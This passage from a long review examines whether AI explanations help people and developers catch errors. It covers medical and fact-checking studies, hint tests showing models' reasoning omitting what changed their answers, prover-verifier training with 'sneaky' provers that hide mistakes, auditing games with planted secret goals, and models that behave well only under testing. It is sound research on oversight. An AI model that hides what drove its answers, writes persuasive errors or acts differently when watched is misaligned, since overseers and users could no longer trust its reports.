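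This account would explain the earlier failures. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question. The medical students faced a similar problem. One explanation, about a heart patient, listed his cholesterol and triglyceride levels and said that statins should take priority for such patients. A student can check the numbers against the question in a few seconds, but has to know the treatment rules to check whether statins come first when triglycerides are that high, and a student who knows those rules could have answered without the AI.

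The formula gives another reason why g and h might change with the AI's accuracy. If people think the AI is right 95% of the time rather than 80%, checking is worth only 4.5 cents, so the 5-cent check is no longer worthwhile. A more accurate AI could therefore make fewer mistakes, but its users could miss a larger share of them.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case because anyone can follow a route from start to exit and confirm that it is right. A diagnosis rarely comes with a proof that is so easy to check. An explanation is useful if it lets the particular user establish whether the answer is right with less work than finding the answer themselves. A heat map usually doesn't, because a doctor who knows which part of the image influenced the model still has to interpret that part.

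### Explanations and the evidence behind them

An AI's fact-check is harder to verify than its solution to a maze but easier than its diagnosis, because a reader can compare the verdict with the documents the AI used. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, four of which it had got wrong. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. Participants had five minutes per claim and could either use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open two source documents without leaving the page.

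The groups differed only in the explanation they got. One read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a third got none.

| | Used the AI's verdict when right | Used the AI's verdict when wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

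The differences in how often people used the AI's verdict were not significant (p = 0.164 across the three groups). Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that written explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people can see the evidence, but the experiment was too small to show that. Each group made only about 280 decisions about wrong verdicts, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect as large as the 4.9 points the medical students lost when they were given explanations. People who saw the explanation of the verdict agreed with the AI a few points more often, whether it was right or wrong. This is the familiar pattern, but here it might be chance.

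Explanations had a clearer effect on how much evidence people read. People given either kind were much less likely to open all the evidence, probably because the explanations summarised it. This saves time when the summary is accurate, but readers may never see the passage that contradicts an inaccurate one. Some participants did compare the explanation with the evidence, and reported that mismatches helped them spot errors in the AI's reasoning.

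All three groups had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents themselves reduced overreliance. People said they relied on the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than on anything else. In early trials, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI when Warren and colleagues asked only whether each claim was true and set no time limit. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit so that people would pay attention to the AI. In the final experiment, people could open the documents with one click but still accepted more than a third of the AI's wrong verdicts.

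### How much the results vary

Some studies find a clear benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding melanomas and recognising harmless lesions, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether the gain came from accepting more right predictions, rejecting more wrong ones, or both.

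In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading explanations made the students significantly less accurate, while correct ones didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. If correct explanations add nothing, then g is zero and an AI would have to make no mistakes to break even.

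The evidence looks more favourable in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026). Of 34 studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' decisions, 23 found a positive effect, 6 had mixed results, 4 found no effect and 1 found a negative effect. Only six studies measured safety. Two found a positive effect, two found a negative effect, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

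These are counts of studies, so a large benefit counts the same as a tiny one. A study can also count as positive because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so it could measure g but not h, because participants never received wrong advice.

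## Does a language model's written reasoning help users judge its answers?

Chatbot users rarely see a heat map or a list of coefficients, but they often see reasoning in ordinary sentences. Many current systems are reasoning models, which developers train to write out steps before answering. The steps look like a person's working, so users may naturally read them as a record of how the model reached its answer, and check the answer by checking the steps.

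A language model's written reasoning may not help users judge an answer if it leaves out what produced the answer, or if it is so long or fluent that they can't find the mistake in it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) treats these as separate problems. It distinguishes an explanation of how a model reasoned, whether or not it reasoned well, from a legible solution, which lets a reader check the answer however the model found it.

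### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Researchers test faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition that points to one option, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

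In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length wasn't a sign of completeness.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 models with published weights. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The rate also varied by type of hint, and the lowest for any type was 35.5%.

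These rates are mostly higher than the 2025 ones, but they are only loosely comparable because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three methods of judging this to the same 10,276 switches, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young's models all date from early 2026 or before, and their rates varied so widely that the leading proprietary models of late 2026 could have almost any rate.

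A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their answer text, which may be the more worrying result for users. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though a short answer leaves out most of the thinking anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the answer is likely to miss the hint, and someone who reads a summary of the thinking may miss it too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries.

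*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint, because the hint can change the reasoning, which then leads to the answer. In one example, a model given a hint reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay unobstructed. A reader who knows some physics could reject that step without knowing about the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers a hint that slightly biases many steps, with the bias building up. That influence would be harder to catch because each step might look reasonable.

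Some of the hints in the *Unspoken Hints* (2025) experiments were correct. If a model copies a correct hint without saying so, its written reasoning is unfaithful but its answer is right, and a user who accepts the answer makes no mistake. So the hint test can't show whether reasoning helps people judge answers, and experiments with people are needed to find out.

### Six ways to lay out the same solution

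*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compares six formats for a model's written reasoning in a study of 50 students. GPT-5 solved school maths problems, logic puzzles and factual questions in every format, and the researchers kept the 27 problems it got right every time. They put one error in some of the solutions. Each student judged all six versions of one problem, some with an error and some without.

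| Format | Planted errors noticed | Right step identified | False alarms on correct solutions | Voted most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no request for reasoning | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 6% |
| Step by step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 22% |
| Step by step, majority vote of five attempts | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 26% |
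| Series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 14% |

The students noticed almost every error in every format, including the direct answer. This may be because they saw six versions of the same problem and could spot an error when one version conflicted with the others, whereas a chatbot user normally sees only one version.

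The formats did differ in how well students could locate the error. Students nearly always picked the right step with plain step-by-step reasoning, but only a little more than half the time with a plan or a template. Yet the plan was the most popular format. Lim and colleagues also conclude that the popular formats caused more false alarms, but the difference was five against two, which could easily be chance.

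Students said they would rely on step-by-step reasoning more than on any other format (4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the direct answer). Lim and colleagues discuss this as calibration of trust, meaning whether people trust a response as much as it deserves. But the students gave these ratings on a separate problem without planted errors, so the ratings don't measure whether trust fell when the reasoning was wrong. In the same ratings, students were most inclined to verify the direct answer. If visible reasoning makes people feel less need to check, it could do harm outside the experiment, where no one tells them to look for errors.

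### When users can't solve the problem themselves

Students can check school arithmetic without much help, so Palod and colleagues used harder questions, from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates because they wanted people who could follow an explanation but not work out the answer. Each of the five groups had 25 people. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

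| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Separate argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and about the same share of the wrong ones. In the terms used for medical explanations, g is about 15 and h is about zero, so the reasoning would raise accuracy however often the model was right, although it didn't help people reject wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures support this for the separate argument, not for the full reasoning.

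Users judged wrong answers most accurately when they saw arguments for and against, but each figure comes from only about 100 judgments, and a 7-point difference between two such figures could easily be due to chance. So could the small differences between showing the full reasoning and showing its summary.

People rated the full reasoning the least helpful for understanding how the model got its answer. They judged answers correctly more often when they found the reasoning unhelpful (66.7%) than when they found it helpful (55.8%). When the reasoning made no sense to them, they tended to reject the answer, and most of those answers were wrong. Confusing reasoning can therefore be a useful warning, and a developer might remove that warning by training the model to write more smoothly.

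### Measuring whether reasoning exposes errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called error verifiability, the degree to which a model's justification lets a reader tell whether the answer is right.

To calculate verifiability, they have a judge accept or reject each answer without the justification, then have a judge do so with it. They sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the verdict without the justification was right. For each group, they calculate the share of verdicts made with the justification that were correct. Verifiability is the unweighted average of the four shares. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

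A judge accepting every answer scores 1 in both groups of right answers and 0 in both groups of wrong ones. Because the four groups count equally, verifiability is then 0.5, the same as guessing.

Since human judges are expensive, Zhu and colleagues mostly used three small language models. Here are the results for two models' solutions to school maths problems:

| Answer, and verdict without the justification | OLMo2-7B (75% accurate) | DeepSeek-V3 (96% accurate) |
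|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 96% | 99% |
| Right, rejected | 89% | 95% |
| Wrong, rejected | 72% | 26% |
| Wrong, accepted | 47% | 7% |
| **Verifiability** | **0.76** | **0.57** |

DeepSeek-V3 makes far fewer mistakes, but judges missed most of them when they read its justifications. They accepted about three quarters of the wrong answers they had rejected without the justification. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability. Exceptions included Llama 4 Maverick, which was 90% accurate on competition maths and had the highest verifiability of the seven.

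Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that models become more persuasive as they become more capable. Another possible explanation is that a strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors may be ones that any judge would struggle to spot. The procedure may also exaggerate the effect. Judges could write brief notes before giving a verdict when they did not see the justification, but had to answer immediately when they did, so they may have missed some errors because they were rushed.

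The paper's claim that further training leaves verifiability flat also looks too pessimistic. For one small model, Tulu 3.1, verifiability rose by roughly 0.1 from the raw model to the finished one on all four question sets the researchers tracked. But on school maths, it fell from 0.85 to 0.82 when the developers trained the model on people's preferences between answers, mostly because judges caught fewer errors.

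Rewriting the justification in numbered steps, in a professional style or in simpler words didn't reliably help, and all three made school maths solutions harder to judge. Making the wording less confident didn't help much either, because the models were poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. Two methods did work on the small models that Zhu and colleagues tried:

- For maths, a model compares the solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrites it to point out doubtful steps. This raised verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08.
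- For factual questions, a stronger model checks each claim, and the rewritten justification marks the ones that are false or that it couldn't verify. This raised verifiability by 0.03 to 0.09.

Both methods give the reader a second opinion, which a change of style cannot do. The fact-checking method is limited because it needs a stronger model. Someone with access to one could ask it the question directly, and the strongest model cannot be checked this way.

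Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 undergraduates on competition maths. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI judges had to answer immediately, a justification raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%. These results fit the idea that an explanation helps when checking it takes less work than solving the problem, since the students could apparently do much of the maths themselves.

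### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

OpenAI had tried in 2024 to make solutions easier to judge during training, rather than rewriting them afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model on school maths, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones.

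The researchers then trained the model, the "prover", against a much weaker "verifier" that used about a thousandth of the computing power in its initial training. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover plays one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns one for incorrect solutions that do.

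The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next set of examples, so the same trick stops working. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every incorrect solution, whatever its source.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. An early sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36, an error anyone can spot. A later one calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to return to the question to see that the solution multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3.

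By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those from before training, and the model was considerably more accurate. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as it did when training rewarded correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the model's accuracy at about 60%, compared with about 80% when only correct answers were rewarded.

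As training went on, honest solutions became easier for people to judge, but sneaky solutions, in which the model hides mistakes, became harder to judge. The finding about sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method needs problems with known answers, and the experiment covered only school maths.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could make its working readable. Kim and Lee built such a system with small models. A "solver" is trained only for correct answers, and a "translator" rewrites its solutions for a weak verifier while keeping the same final answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. When Kim and Lee trained a single model roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had, it got only 22.3%.

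Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to judge. The translator writes its text after the solver has produced an answer, so the text is a post-hoc explanation and may not describe how the solver worked. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. However, in the mathematical version of Kim and Lee's game, the translator tries to convince the verifier even when the solver is wrong. The user is safe only if the verifier can't be fooled, and people with 45 seconds to check a solution could be fooled.

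## Can developers find and repair faults by examining how a model works?

If seeing how a model works helps anyone catch errors, it should help developers. They may have weeks to examine the model, can run it as often as they like, and can change it before anyone relies on it, while someone checking a single answer may have less than a minute to accept or reject it.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method in the project produced if-then rules that people could read, and one of these rules predicted that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

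The rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia looked absurd, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent them home without the care that had lowered their risk.

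The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They could have fixed it, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care. The project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but a researcher could fix it by changing the weight for asthma.

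Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They fitted the same kind of additive model as an EBM, with one graph for each input and ten more for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than the best black box they tried, at 0.849. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspect that these patients also received care earlier or more aggressively.

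The lung disease and chest pain graphs are better evidence than the asthma graph that reading a model can reveal faults, because the team already knew about the asthma problem. According to the 2017 AAAS abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but the readable rules didn't include it. So a readable model fitted alongside a black box can miss faults in the black box.

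The researchers could probably have found all three patterns by testing the neural network instead. They could have switched asthma from "no" to "yes" for every patient, recorded the average change in predicted risk, and done the same for the other 45 inputs, which would take a computer very little time. But this test might miss a pattern that depends on several inputs at once, and 46 inputs can form 15,180 groups of three. The additive model's predictions depend only on its 56 graphs, so someone who has read them all has seen everything the model can do, although they may not have recognised what was wrong.

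Some of the graphs are hard to judge. For example, predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but the second could also be an accident of the data. The asthma graph was easy to question because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous.

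### Why a repaired model can score worse

Each graph adds to or subtracts from a patient's total score, which is the logarithm of the odds of dying. In an invented example, a patient with asthma has a total of −2, including −0.5 for asthma, which gives a predicted risk of 12%. If a developer deletes the asthma graph, the total becomes −1.5 and the risk 18%. If the developer redraws it so that asthma adds 0.5, the total becomes −1 and the risk 27%.

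Suppose that the test data contain 100 such patients, of whom 12 died. The original model correctly predicts 12 deaths, while the redrawn one predicts 27. The redrawn model also ranks many asthmatic survivors as higher risk than other patients who died, so we should expect its AUC on the original data to be somewhat lower, though Caruana and colleagues don't report it.

That lower score would be misleading because the patients in the test data received the same intensive care as those in the training data, and the hospital needs to know how many would die without it. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana notes that learning these patterns raises a model's test accuracy. A developer who chose the version with the higher score would therefore choose the unedited model, which is the dangerous one. That model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict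 what will happen to patients under their usual care, but it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

The developer also can't determine from the data how far to raise the asthma graph. Finding out would mean withholding intensive care from some asthmatic patients, which would be unethical, so the new value has to come from medical judgment. Dropping the asthma column and refitting the model might not remove the problem, because related inputs, such as wheezing, could pick up part of the same pattern.

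### An X-ray model that recognised the hospital

Images don't come with a graph for each input, so developers usually use heat maps to look for faults. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known case, a network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

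The network also did worse on each hospital alone than on the two together, with an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. This can happen when a model recognises where an X-ray was taken. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of NIH's, so a model that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have an AUC of 0.861.

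Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right more than 99.9% of the time for Mount Sinai and NIH. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. The token's appearance varied between hospitals.

Covering the token might not have fixed the model, because the images contained many other clues to the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The heat maps also don't show that the pneumonia network used the token, because they came from the network that named hospitals. The evidence that the pneumonia network relied on the hospital comes from comparing its accuracy on different sets of X-rays.

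The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) describes a more direct use of heat maps, on models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The maps showed that the models relied on left-right markers and the corners of the image, in addition to the lungs or instead of them. A marker in the corner obviously has nothing to do with disease, but some misleading cues are harder to recognize.

### Looking for a fault that nobody has described

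Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults to test this. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In some of the training sets, they added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every image in one category.

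The researchers confirmed each fault by adding the cue to images that the network had put in other categories. A network counted as faulty if it then put more than 85% of these images in the category associated with the cue, and as sound if it put fewer than 10% there. They then compared explanations from faulty and sound networks.

When an image contained the tag, heat maps from both the faulty and the sound networks highlighted it. For dog breeds, the researchers measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The simplest kind of heat map scored 0.71 for the faulty networks and 0.76 for the sound ones. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it. A blurred background was hard to detect from the heat maps even when the researchers knew to look for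 it.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed model. Some received a warning about possible misleading cues. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the table gives the medians.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
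|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations were effective without a warning. That seems a little too pessimistic, since heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. Some people may have noticed a problem. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who feels unsure about a model still has to find the cause of the problem.

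*Explainer Divergence Scores*, a reply published in 2022, proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may be able to detect unknown cues. Both results could be right, because an explanation might contain the necessary information without a developer noticing it.

Once someone suspects that a model relies on a particular cue, testing for it directly works much better than any of these explanations. When the researchers added the tag and counted how many predictions changed, the results for faulty and sound networks differed by at least 75 percentage points. An explanation is therefore most useful when it suggests a cue that nobody had thought to test.

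### Guessing the fault from a model's mistakes

Developers can also look for patterns in a model's mistakes. Slice discovery algorithms sort the mistakes into groups of similar images, called slices, and a developer tries to identify what the images in each slice have in common. If many of the mistakes made by a self-driving car's vision system involve stop signs in snow, the company might collect more pictures of snowy roads.

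Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether the descriptions are right. They showed 15 computer science students with machine learning experience 12 slices each from a network that detected objects such as trains and giraffes. For each slice, the students described a kind of image on which they thought the network did badly. The researchers found other images that fit the description and counted the description as correct if the network was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on those images than on images of the object in general.

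Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 35% were correct when the students had seen a random selection of mistakes, compared with 49% with an algorithm called PlaneSpot and 73% with another called Domino. Only Domino was significantly better than the random selection. It is one of the clearer successes among tools that help people find faults, although more than a quarter of the descriptions made with it were wrong.

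Descriptions weren't more likely to be correct when a slice was easy to describe. When at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice fit the student's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the slices from the two algorithms. A description can fit a slice and still be wrong because the algorithms look for mistakes. They can pick out the few pictures of broccoli on pizza that the network got wrong and leave out the many it got right. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the algorithms' slices.

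The students could only have discovered which descriptions were wrong by trying the network on more images that fit each description, as the researchers did, not by studying the slices for longer.

### Does expertise help?

In the experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, practitioners with interpretability tools finished sooner but were less accurate. More experience might prevent this. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Everyone had SHAP charts and could write their own code. They then answered ten questions about the data and the model.

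The novices got 80.9% of the questions right and the experts 74.2%. The groups were small and their scores varied widely, so the gap could easily be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that the experts understood the model better. The novices studied every chart and largely accepted what it showed. The experts skimmed, trusted their own first impressions, and often ignored SHAP because they didn't know how it calculated its values.

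Some experts noticed charts that suggested the model had overfitted to a few unusual passengers. Several blamed SHAP for what might have been a real fault, and only two recognised that the problem lay in the data or the model. Such confusion is hard to avoid with post-hoc explanations, because a strange chart can mean that either the model or the explanation is wrong. The asthma graph was part of the model, so a strange pattern in it could only mean that the model was wrong.

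The interviews involved small numbers of people, whose average age was 25, and the quiz didn't test whether they could find a planted fault. The study is better evidence about how people make mistakes with SHAP than about how often they do.

### Searching inside language models

Language models have far too many parts for anyone to read one by one, and a concept may be spread across many of them. Sparse autoencoders are a popular attempt to sort this out. At each word, a language model holds a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild that list, x, as a sum:

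x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of activations called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both errors in rebuilding x and the use of many features at once, so almost all the f's are zero at any given word. Another language model then labels each feature from the text where it is active. A developer who wants to know why a chatbot flattered someone can check whether a feature labelled "praise" was active.

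Even if a sparse autoencoder closely reconstructs a model's activations, the features it finds may not be the ones the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of those features.

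Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice by using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were absent from the training examples. The team compared them with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Developers fit the weights to prompts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. The linear probes did better and needed little compute, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

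Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that this was the wrong test because even a perfect list of features might not help a classifier recognise new kinds of harmful prompt. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision also rested on several other failed applications and on known defects, such as missing features, and thought that most of the promising uses were in discovery and suggesting hypotheses. Marks put less weight on discovery, estimating that about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems nobody had anticipated. Marks thought most of the value comes from overseeing a model's reasoning when nobody has data that isolate the unwanted part.

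A probe for harmful intent, like the check for a hospital tag, finds only what a developer already wants to look for and has labelled examples of. A sparse autoencoder's list of features might also draw attention to something nobody had thought of, but sparse autoencoders don't seem clearly better than simpler methods at this either. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that the autoencoders initially looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but that simple alternatives gave similar results.

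### Planted faults and natural ones

In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to have a hidden fault, such as a secret goal, and investigators try to find it. Comparing investigators with and without a tool shows how much the tool helps. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools that read a model's activations clearly helped in earlier games. But in a game that Marks and others ran, searching the training data by meaning also worked well. A company usually has its own training data, so it could run such a search without any tool for reading activations.

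Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find, because researchers create them with brief extra training on one narrow behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked for faults that had arisen naturally. They collected a model's responses to real users' prompts, then had a second AI pick out surprising behaviour and edit the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function with two inputs, named "max" and "min". With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. It had apparently based its answer on the names instead of the arithmetic.

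The researchers turned many such experiments into a prediction test. An AI agent saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The edit counted as changing it if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less frequent, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15 points. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools:

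- a sparse autoencoder
- a model that describes activations in ordinary language
- a model that answers questions about activations

None of the tools improved the agents' predictions for either of the two target models, whether the agents came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The tools changed the agents' answers, but misled them about as often as they helped. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The tool that writes descriptions stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

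One limitation is that the agents could read the models' activations but not change them. Researchers often change activations to see what happens, but Karvonen and colleagues ruled this out because it would come too close to running the experiment whose result the agents had to predict. The target models were also fairly small, and tools might be more useful on larger ones.

Still, behavioural testing did very well by comparison. The researchers edited the prompts and counted the results to get the answers they judged the tools against, and a complete investigation cost about $1 to $2. A developer who wants to know why a model made a particular mistake should probably start with such tests.

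Behavioural tests miss models that behave well only while being tested. Barez and colleagues give this kind of deception as a reason to study what happens inside models, but they write that it isn't clear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. The closest thing to a test of this is auditing games, in which researchers deliberately train hidden faults into models. Interpretability tools did help in these games, but a fault that arises naturally may look different inside the model.

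### Do repairs improve accuracy on new data?

A developer who has found a fault still needs to fix it. In explanatory interactive learning, people correct a model's explanations as well as its answers. The model shows a prediction with a heat map, a person marks any region that it shouldn't use, and the developer retrains the model with a penalty:

loss = prediction error + λ × reliance on the marked regions

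A larger λ pushes the model harder to ignore what people have marked.

People seem able to give useful corrections, at least on simple tasks. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) showed 713 people blurred photographs with a box where a model had supposedly found a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm or move the box. Their corrections were generally good, and it made little difference whether the model's mistakes came early or late. But the model was fictitious, so nobody could retrain it to see whether the corrections improved it. Pesenti and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of feedback helped ordinary people adjust spam filters and scientists remove misleading cues from their models.

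The penalty would probably not have fixed the pneumonia network. A doctor might mark the metal token, but the network could still recognise the hospital from dozens of other regions, and marking all of those would cover the lungs.

Zech and colleagues showed that changing the training data could remove the hospital's influence on the model's predictions. They built several training sets of the same size, which differed in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. In the most lopsided set, 9.9% of Mount Sinai's patients had pneumonia, compared with 0.1% of NIH's. In the balanced set, 5% had it at both, so recognising the hospital didn't help the model predict pneumonia.

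| Training data | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia 99 times as common at Mount Sinai | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Equally common at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |

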